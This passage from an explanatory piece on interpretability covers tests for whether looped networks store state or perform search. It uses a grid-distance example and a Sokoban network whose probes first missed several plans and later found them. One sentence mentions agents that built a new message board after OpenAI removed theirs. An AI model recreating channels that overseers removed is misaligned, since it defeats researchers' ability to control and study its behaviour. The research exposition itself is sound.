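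The experimenter can also erase part of the carried state. If performance drops, the system needed something stored there, provided that the erasure didn't simply disrupt its computation. Taufeeque and colleagues reduced this risk by substituting values that the network could have computed itself. If performance doesn't drop, the system may have rebuilt what it lost. Suppose that after tick 3 someone resets every number in the grid except the goal's. The start then receives its 4 at tick 7 instead of tick 4. Whether this does any harm depends on the stopping rule, since the traveller still gets a route if the loop runs for ten ticks but not if it stops after six.

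Limiting how much the state can hold gives a finer result. If each square in the open grid can store numbers only up to 3, so that 3 means "three or more", the squares on both sides of the start hold a 3 and the traveller can't choose between them. Journeys from squares closer to the goal are unaffected. A failure that begins at a certain distance suggests that the state holds something like distance, and shows how far ahead the system depends on it.

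In text-based loops, researchers can erase state simply by leaving out the conversation, as Pan and colleagues did for the second judge in their essay experiment. But erasing text may leave the cause of a behaviour in place, as when OpenAI removed the agents' message board and the agents built another.

### When a test for search fails

Tests for search in the Sokoban network have given conflicting results. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues reported finding no sign of several plans at once and no mechanism for choosing between them. They later found both in the same network.

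The design of the earlier tests helps explain the difference. One probe looked for a value attached to each plan, but the network stores no such separate score. The direction probes were trained to predict where a box would actually go, so any trace of a rejected route counted as an error. Their training data also left out the first five steps of each level because the plan was still forming. In the level with two equally good routes, the network had chosen a route by its second move.

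These decisions were defensible, but the tests could rule out only particular ways of comparing plans. A looped language model has no board-like layout that researchers could use to work out which other ways to look for.
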